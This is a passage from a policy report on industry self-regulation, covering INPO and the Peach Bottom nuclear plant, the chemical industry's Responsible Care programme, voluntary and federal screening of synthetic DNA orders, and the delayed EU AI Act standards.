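INPO graded the sites from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or a 4. INPO had not given any site a 5 since the late 1980s. It did not publish the grades, but once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them the grade of every site. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. Confidentiality presumably makes people more willing to talk to inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the grades are fair.

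INPO shared some information with the government. It met with the NRC four times a year and notified the agency of serious problems at particular plants.

The operators also had a financial reason to care about one another's grades. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the cost of damages from a large accident at any plant. Jack Devanney writes in *Why is INPO far more effective than…* that the owners in effect insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney is a harsh critic of the NRC, so he may overstate INPO's strength. But if he is right about the insurance, operators have little choice but to join INPO, even though membership is formally voluntary.

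### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania shows how much this system could achieve by itself. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a letter to the board of its operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company. John Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC for the company. The company's management accepted full responsibility for failing to correct the problems.

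INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the company's chief executive and chief operating officer. They returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", then sent a special letter because the company's managers had reacted so defensively to the findings. According to the oil spill commission, a 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for another fifteen months.

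In June 1986 the NRC also fined the company $200,000 for errors by licensed operators, which it thought indicated a generally complacent attitude. INPO inspected the plant again in October, found some improvement, and raised its grade to 4. In November the NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive privately to express concern. The company reorganised its nuclear management at the end of the year, but this did not change attitudes at the plant.

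The NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987) reports that the agency received information on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later, the NRC ordered the company to shut down, within 36 hours, the one reactor still running. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months. If so, INPO raised the plant's grade at about the time its operators were sleeping on duty.

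Interviewees later told the company that everyone in the control room had been asleep on one occasion, and that licensed operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* describes the sleeping as a deliberate practice that managers knew about and tolerated. Announced inspections every year or so are a poor way to catch people sleeping at night, but INPO had identified the weak management that let it happen.

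The NRC had a broad legal ground for closing the plant. In its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), it explained that it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. The agency did not have to wait for an accident or for a reading to cross a fixed limit.

Closing the plant did not immediately change the company's attitude. Its recovery plan of August 1987 mostly blamed the operators. INPO told a committee of the company's board that the basic approach to managing nuclear plants had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. In September, its executives gave the NRC's commissioners the impression that the problems lay mainly at the plant, which the commissioners rejected. A spokesman called the chairman's rebuke the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard him give, according to the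 Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

INPO gave the closed plant a 5 again that month. When its team presented more findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to show INPO the notes from its internal investigation. It agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

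By the end of January 1988 the company had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organisation and was looking outside for a senior executive to lead it. A veteran of the Navy's nuclear programme now ran the site, and the manager of the company's better-rated Limerick plant had moved to Peach Bottom. Later that year the NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine and decided to fine 33 current or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* describes these as the first civil penalties on individual operators. In April 1989 the NRC let the plant restart. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that NRC staff thought the changes had reached the "root causes".

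INPO was probably right about the company's managers from the start, and it gave the board an independent account while executives were minimising the problem. But more than two years of private warnings achieved little while the reactors were still earning money. Both organisations seem to have mattered, INPO by diagnosing much of the problem and the NRC by making it too expensive to ignore.

### Fewer unplanned shutdowns

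Supporters of INPO often point to the fall in unplanned reactor shutdowns, which are often a sign of faulty equipment or a mistake by the crew. A typical American reactor had several a year in the early 1980s, and by the late 1990s the average was less than one.

There were possible causes besides INPO. The NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and owners lose money whenever a reactor stops. To separate INPO's effect from these, researchers would need to compare its members' plants with similar plants outside it, but practically every operator had joined at about the same time. The economists Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, mention this as a general difficulty with studying programmes in concentrated industries.

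The number of shutdowns is also an imperfect measure of safety. A reactor may run for months without a shutdown even though its operators sleep on duty, and a manager who wants to keep the number low may hesitate to stop a reactor that has developed a fault.

### What Responsible Care required

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in the late 1980s and required all its members to take part, although companies did not have to join the association.

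Andrew King and Michael Lenox, who studied the American programme in its first years, report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore suffer for a careless one's mistakes, much as a reactor operator could.

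Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered emergency planning, pollution, chemical process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the use of products after sale. The codes contained more than a hundred management practices but set no performance levels. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

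Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the study. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for the weak enforcement, as it had been for securities dealers in the 1930s. The codes gave companies much to do, but they had no result that would trigger action, no outside check and no credible penalty, which are most of what makes a proposal concrete.

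These gaps allowed a company to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified collective action problems of this kind as a weakness of Responsible Care. Campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group also tested the companies' openness in 1992 by telephoning 192 plants with nine questions about safety and environmental policies, which the programme required companies to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called.

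In 1996 the association introduced reviews by people from other companies, but these were not audits and did not look for breaches of the law. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give them the information.

Some critics saw the programme as a way of forestalling regulation, and the association had always tried to protect its members from government intervention. If that was the aim, it only partly succeeded. The codes may have delayed some rules, but Congress had already required plants to report their toxic releases, and the federal workplace safety agency issued a standard for preventing chemical accidents in 1992. By 2002, Li and colleagues write, the association recognised that regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements.

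### Pollution by members and non-members

King and Lenox used the toxic release reports to test whether members became cleaner. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals, based on the smallest spill of each that the government treats as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

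King and Lenox found that members tended to be dirtier than other companies at the outset. Dirty companies might have joined to learn how to improve, or for protection from criticism. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but there was still no sign that the programme had helped. This method depends heavily on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

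Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same years. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

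Companies chose whether to join the programme, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. If companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

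They looked for reasons companies might join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. If local pressure in New Jersey forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, for example, the whole company can join Responsible Care more cheaply because it has already done some of the work. That pressure should not directly change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes. If the Louisiana plant pollutes more than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join, membership is a plausible cause.

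Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from joining offset nearly four years of that decline.

Their method assumes that a company does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another, and many companies probably do. But that would make members look cleaner than the programme had made them, so it does not explain the increase. The size of the increase is less certain. The working paper, which used a somewhat smaller sample, found an increase only in some of its models, and put it at 7 to 9% for air pollution relative to plant size.

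King and Lenox had described how a pollution programme could increase pollution. Membership can act as a kind of insurance, because a company can point to it after an accident or when campaigners complain. If outsiders cannot tell careful members from careless ones, they put less pressure on the careless ones, who may then make less effort.

### Fewer accidents, at least at first

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme lowered the estimate to 0.66 accidents. The effect could therefore be large or modest, but both estimates suggest that the programme reduced accidents.

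A company has its own reasons to prevent accidents, which injure its workers, stop production and destroy equipment, but more of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. It makes sense that a programme without penalties would work better on accidents, since the company also gains from preventing them and the programme only has to spread good methods. The benefit may not have lasted, though. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents.

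### What happened after outside certification

The association approved mandatory third-party certification in 2002 and required it from 2005. Every member had to obtain a first certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. The research on pollution probably contributed to this change. According to a federal government report cited in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King and Lenox's work played a direct role in improving the programme. As with the missing odd eighths on Nasdaq, academics had exposed a weakness from outside. This was possible only because the government had made companies publish their emissions, and King and Lenox thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

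Yet nobody has shown that certification helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes at other plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically significant effect, although an early draft had reported a reduction. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

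These results do not prove that certification was useless. Companies knew in 2002 that it was coming, so some may have improved before 2005, which would make the later change look smaller. But the certificates covered a company's management system, and a plant could presumably have a well-documented system without cutting its emissions much.

### Four possible explanations

The table below shows the main differences between the programmes. The third column is useful because the chemical industry added outside checks while most other things stayed the same.

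| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Responsible Care from 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator behind the programme | Can close a plant if it loses confidence in the operator | Mainly penalises breaches of specific rules | Same |
| Outside inspection | Long visits by INPO staff and people from other utilities | Self-assessment, with peer review from 1996 | Third-party certification |
| Shared damage to reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
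| Number of companies | 26 utilities in about 2010 | 130 to 160 members, in an industry of about 1,500 companies | Still only part of the industry |
| Measured effect | Unclear, as there is no comparison group | No better on pollution and perhaps worse, but fewer accidents in the early years | No detectable improvement |

Shared damage to reputation helps to explain why the programmes exist. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that such codes appear only in industries that the public distrusts. Both industries had this motive, so its presence alone cannot explain why one programme seems to have worked better, but it was probably stronger for nuclear operators, who also faced a shared bill for damages. King and Lenox add that a chemical company's pollution hurts the industry's reputation only if people notice it, and that an association can try to change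 public perceptions instead of reducing the pollution.

These cases support outside inspection less than one might expect. Certification made no measurable difference to chemical plants, and a rating of 5 from INPO did not make Philadelphia Electric run Peach Bottom properly. Sending 20 experienced people to a site for two weeks is a much more serious check than certifying a management system, but somebody still has to act on what the inspectors find. King and Lenox concluded that a programme may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know what a company is doing and have no stake in protecting it.

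The small number of nuclear operators surely made peer pressure easier. A chief executive can remember the grades of 25 colleagues and will meet them again next year, whereas 160 chemical companies cannot watch one another nearly as closely, and most of the industry was not in the programme. Utilities also competed less than chemical makers did, because government regulated their markets, so they had less to lose by sharing safety methods. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* notes that antitrust is less of a concern for regulated utilities than for oil companies. Frontier AI companies are about as few as the nuclear operators, or fewer, but they compete much harder, so they may find it more difficult to imitate INPO than one would expect from their number alone.

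The best evidence is for the regulator's power to close plants, mostly because of Peach Bottom. The inspectors, the other chief executives and the threat to the industry's reputation were all present in 1985 and 1986, but the company still failed to correct its problems. It reorganised in 1986, but not enough, and made much deeper changes only after it had lost the use of the plant. Rees himself called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", in a later article that King and Lenox quote. They also report that INPO has twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

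When political opposition blocked federal and state rules on toxic coal ash, electric utilities relied on a voluntary plan for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of material containing the ash. The oil spill commission used this case to argue that self-policing should supplement government oversight and never replace it. A federal rule might not have prevented the failure, but the spill is a warning about relying on a utility's voluntary plan without government oversight.

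A regulator that can close plants will not necessarily be strict. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999) accused the NRC of letting major safety problems fester and argued that it lacked either the resources or the commitment to do its job. It said many observers thought the industry had captured the agency. When security guards at Peach Bottom were found asleep, some twenty years after operators there had been, the NRC neither fined the company nor closed the plant. The threat behind INPO has therefore probably varied in strength over time, and operators will have been aware of this.

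## Screening of synthetic DNA orders, 2009 to 2026

Unlike nuclear operators, who knew that a federal agency could close their plants, the companies that make synthetic DNA never had a regulator with that power. In 2009 several of the leading companies agreed to check what they sold and who was buying it, but American law still did not require these checks in late 2026.

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule from chemicals and ships it. Products range from short single strands, called oligonucleotides, to complete genes. Some manufacturers also sell benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract laboratories.

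A few DNA sequences are dangerous because they carry the instructions for a toxin or a virus. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without using any live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that one of the scientists meant this as a warning about terrorism. Other experts think people overstate the danger, because building a working pathogen takes practical skill that a novice can't get from a sequence.

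Screening an order means checking both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of known genes, and if it resembles part of a listed pathogen or toxin, a biologist decides whether the match is a concern. Many matches are false alarms, so this step takes time and expertise. The company also confirms the customer's identity and, if the sequence is worrying, asks how the customer plans to use it. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or contact the FBI.

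### Why the companies wanted rules

In 2004 George Church, a biologist at Harvard, made one of the first proposals to screen every order. He suggested comparing orders with a list of dangerous pathogens and setting up a clearinghouse to investigate matches. He also described how to test the system and how to pay for it. At least one company, Blue Heron Biotech, was already screening its orders.

That December, Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with sentences of 25 years to life. But the law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered vaccinia, the related virus used as the smallpox vaccine. DNA makers worried that they might unwittingly help someone commit a serious felony by filling an ordinary order. In 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, recommended repealing the law. The law is a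 fairly good example of what people fear from early legislation, although it was a criminal ban, not a screening scheme.

In June 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to agree on security practices. According to Epstein and colleagues, the founders wanted to avoid more laws like the one of 2004, but also wanted a robust regulatory structure in place before anything bad happened. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that they worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders, which was ready by October 2007. The consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

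In December 2006 the advisory board went further than the companies, recommending mandatory screening standards and a rule that federally funded researchers buy only from companies that met them. It admitted that scientists did not agree on how to define a dangerous sequence. A group of federal agencies considered the report in 2007 and chose voluntary guidelines instead, because these would be easier to update than a law and would not require a new regulatory system.

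### The standards contest of 2009

Five German companies had formed their own group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), which circulated a draft code of conduct in 2008. Under the code, software would compare each order with GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences run by the US government, and a human expert would identify the closest match. If that match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before filling the order. Many suppliers already worked roughly this way, but the experts' time was expensive and the price of DNA was falling.

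In July 2009 the IASB announced that it would release the final code that November. Shortly afterwards two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed a standard that was cheaper and faster but less thorough. Software would compare orders with a list of worrying sequences, which the companies would keep updating, and no human would analyse the results. Critics objected that many companies were already doing better, and GeneArt and DNA2.0 had withdrawn the proposal by September.

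The IASB finished its code on 3 November. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped write it, planned to invite every company in the industry to join. He told a reporter that "if enough people do that, the war will be over", according to Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*. All five IASB companies pledged to adopt the code, but other companies were still considering it.

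They soon chose a different organisation with much the same rules. On 19 November GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies launched the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol also required a human expert to review potentially dangerous orders, so the two companies that had proposed screening orders without experts had agreed to use them.

The contest is therefore some evidence against expecting an industry left to itself to settle on the cheapest standard. Criticism was apparently enough to defeat a cheaper one within about two months. But federal officials had been working on guidelines since 2007 and published a draft eight days after the IGSC's launch, so the industry was not entirely left to itself. It is hard to tell how much the prospect of those guidelines influenced GeneArt and DNA2.0.

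### The consortium's protocol

The IGSC's members agreed to screen the sequence of every order against at least one large public database and a database of regulated pathogens that the consortium was still compiling. An expert would accept a flagged order, accept it subject to further checks on the customer, or reject it. Members also agreed to collect customers' contact details, check their names against official lists, and keep records for eight years. Customers had to explain the intended use of any sequence they bought from a regulated pathogen.

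The protocol was quite specific about what to measure and what result should trigger action, but much weaker on who would check the companies. Before joining, a company has to demonstrate that it can screen orders, but the IGSC does not require any later test, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). No law penalised a member that stopped screening properly. Responsible Care had similar gaps, and its codes were much vaguer about what a company had to do.

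The IGSC claimed in its founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, that its five members had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. By 2026 it had 36 members, with about 80% of the global market according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a review of the law. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first came from the companies themselves and covered only gene synthesis, which had been a small part of the synthetic DNA market a few years earlier.

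A large market share also doesn't mean that most companies take part. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) at Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field, treat screening by more than 80% of companies as a goal for 2030. For security, the number of companies that don't screen probably matters more than their combined sales, because a malicious customer needs only one supplier.

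### Voluntary guidance, 2010 to 2023

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its final guidelines, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in October 2010. The guidance recommended that providers check every customer and every order of double-stranded DNA, follow up anything suspicious, and ask the FBI for advice if doubts remained. The recommendations had no legal force, even for researchers with federal grants.

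The government had an industry scheme to copy, but this did not make its guidelines stricter. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of synthetic biology policy, describes the government's recommendations as weaker and narrower than the companies' own. Epstein and colleagues write that HHS described the warning signs in a customer's behaviour in more detail than the IGSC had, but that some people in industry thought the guidelines set a lower standard than companies had already adopted.

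During the public consultation, some respondents asked HHS for an official database of dangerous sequences. The department replied that it could not yet produce one that companies could use consistently. This was reasonable, because the National Academies had concluded in a study that year that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Companies had not solved this problem, and earlier government involvement would not have solved it either.

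The J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) evaluated the guidelines in 2015 and found that they had worked "reasonably well" and that voluntary compliance was widespread. It also noted that federally funded scientists made up a very large share of American customers for double-stranded DNA. If the government required these scientists to buy only from companies that screened, suppliers would have a strong incentive to comply. The advisory board had recommended such a requirement nine years earlier.

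Officials had preferred guidelines to a law partly because guidelines are easier to change, and HHS had promised to review its guidelines regularly. But HHS did not publish a revised version until October 2023, thirteen years after the original. The White House had begun a review in 2018, but it lapsed, and HHS started again in 2020. The IGSC had updated its own protocol in 2017 and 2020.

The 2023 version of the HHS guidance extended screening to RNA, single-stranded DNA and harmful sequences from organisms that were not on the official lists. It also included recommendations for research institutions, resellers and the makers of benchtop machines. HHS still had no complete database of dangerous sequences and encouraged industry groups to keep developing one.

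### From guidance to conditions on funding

The first attempt at a binding rule came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework, out of concern that AI could make it easier to design or build dangerous organisms. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) came out in April, and the government revised it that September. Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed the framework.

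Suppliers would have vouched for their own compliance. The executive order had also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests, but neither had done so before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The funding rule was due to take effect on 26 April. On 5 May Trump signed another executive order calling for agencies to revise or replace the framework and to enforce the new version more strictly.

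The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns for mandatory screening, describes it in detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Under the policy, NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences, and test both suppliers and the screening tools they use. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screening tool has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

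| | Consortium protocol, 2009 | HHS guidelines, 2010 | Framework, 2024 | National policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Members | Nobody | Federally funded buyers | Federally funded buyers |
| Who checks suppliers | IGSC, but only when a company joins | Nobody | Suppliers themselves | NIST |
| Penalty | None in law | None | Supplier loses federally funded customers | Buyer can lose funding for up to five years |

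The 2026 policy is the first scheme with all four parts of a concrete proposal. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, Stanford University bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories or suppliers that serve only private customers, and a later president could change it.

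Closing that gap would take a law. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders. The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass them early in the session that begins in January 2027.

Britain published guidelines in October 2024 that resemble the American ones of 2023 and are also voluntary. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would instead require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. They expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.

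### Did the industry scheme hasten binding rules?

Officials borrowed from the companies' screening standards. The IGSC's 2017 protocol restricted DNA from regulated pathogens to *bona fide* research institutions, and HHS used the same term in its 2023 guidelines. In 2022 California told its state university system to write rules for buying synthetic DNA and to consider adopting the IGSC's criteria. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that Congress can simply codify what responsible companies already do.

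Voluntary screening also gave some companies a reason to want a law. A company that screens has to pay experts, while its competitors might not, and *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* points out that this disadvantage grows as DNA gets cheaper. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

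Their support doesn't prove that a law would serve the public. Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, because large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Free screening software should reduce this advantage. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began developing one such tool in 2019, and the non-profit IBBIS offers another.

The industry scheme probably didn't speed up federal action much. The advisory board recommended a funding condition in 2006, three years before the IGSC had a protocol, and the government first tried to impose such a condition in 2024. The protocol was available for most of the period from 2006 to 2018, when Mehta and Hopkins count only 3 federal actions on screening, including reports, letters and bills. They count 18 from 2022 to early 2026, and attribute the increase largely to the pandemic, fears about AI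 and national security.

It is less clear whether the protocol also caused the delay. JCVI's finding that most companies complied voluntarily may have made a rule seem less urgent, and HHS made no serious effort to update its guidelines for several years afterwards. But federal officials must have chosen the voluntary approach before the IGSC announced its protocol, because their own draft followed within days. By then they could have read the IASB's draft code, and they knew that some companies already screened orders. Industry's efforts may have made officials less inclined to regulate, but nobody seems to have shown that they would otherwise have acted sooner.

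The government could have made the IGSC's protocol a condition of research grants in 2010, much as the National Institutes of Health had done with its own recombinant DNA guidelines in 1976. Such a rule would have had the same two gaps as the 2024 framework, because reliable tests of screening tools did not yet exist and the rule would not have covered privately funded buyers.

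## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the main modern example of government-first regulation. The EU set binding but broadly worded duties and left others to write most of the technical detail afterwards. American officials did roughly the opposite with DNA screening, where they had a workable scheme to copy but left it voluntary for years.

The Act has two main sets of rules. One covers *high-risk systems*, which include software for sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices. The other covers *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT.

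A high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". A company that sells recruitment software cannot tell from this phrase which test to run or what score is good enough. *Harmonised standards*, technical documents from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to settle such questions. The European Commission checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law, then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities assume that a company following the standard meets the matching requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show compliance in another way. American states similarly gave legal force to engineers' boiler code, but the engineers had already finished writing it.

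A code of practice details the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. Companies can rely on it to show compliance, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the detail | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
| Who writes it | A committee of companies, researchers, consumer groups and others | Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office |
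| Work began | May 2023 | September 2024 |
| First deadline | April 2025 | May 2025 |
| Result | First standard cited in October 2026 | Code published in July 2025 |
| When the duties apply | December 2027 and August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

### The late standards

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from the committee drafting them, gives the original deadline as April 2025. Euronews (2025) gave it as August 2025, but by then the standards bodies expected the work to run into 2026.

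In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission made a new request for standards, with a deadline of August 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so even if the committee had met the new deadline, companies would have received the standards in the month they had to comply. The committee projected that the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter.

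In October 2025 the standards bodies took what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the usual working groups commented on them. If a draft then did well in public consultation, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

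The Commission announced the first citation of a standard on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. The announcement came eleven weeks after the original start date for the duties and well over three years after the first request. The standard, EN 18286, covers a company's internal procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its systems, known as quality management, but does not specify how accurate recruitment software must be. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act.

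The committee blamed the complexity of the work, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. People from more than 20 countries took part. The newsletter adamleonsmith adds that the standards bodies had limited resources and a tight timetable, and that existing international work did not cover some of the Act's requirements. The committee therefore had to develop some of the material from scratch.

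Although the committee included consumer groups and researchers, its work was not very open to outsiders. In November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The standards were late, and they are also at some risk of capture by industry. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that heavy industry involvement in setting standards could dilute the Act's limits on AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight.

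### Why the dates moved

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Stand-alone systems received sixteen more months, until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products received twelve more months, until 2 August 2028.

The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, gives two main reasons. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements needed to apply the law. The second delay had little to do with a lack of technical knowledge, since member states could have appointed their authorities without knowing how to test a recruitment tool.

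As a fallback, the Act also allowed the Commission to write its own *common specifications* if the standards bodies missed a deadline. In April 2025 a spokesperson said the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were not ready (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*). But the preamble lists common specifications and other guidance among the things that were late.

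Some companies wanted a delay for broader reasons. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They complained that unclear and overlapping rules hurt European competitiveness. The Commission refused at the time, and when it proposed the Omnibus that November, it left the start date for general-purpose models unchanged. The EU therefore postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which still lacked the necessary technical detail, but kept to the timetable for general-purpose models, which had it. This is fairly good evidence that the missing detail mattered.

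Germany led another campaign, over products such as machinery, medical devices and toys. EU safety law already covered these products, and the AI Act added a second set of requirements. Germany and its allies wanted the older laws to handle AI instead. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that this dispute broke up the negotiations on 28 April 2026, although the Council and Parliament already broadly agreed on the new dates. The deal of 7 May moved only machinery to the older laws. The campaign therefore nearly prevented the postponement rather than causing it, because if talks had failed again, the high-risk duties could have taken effect in August with no standard in place.

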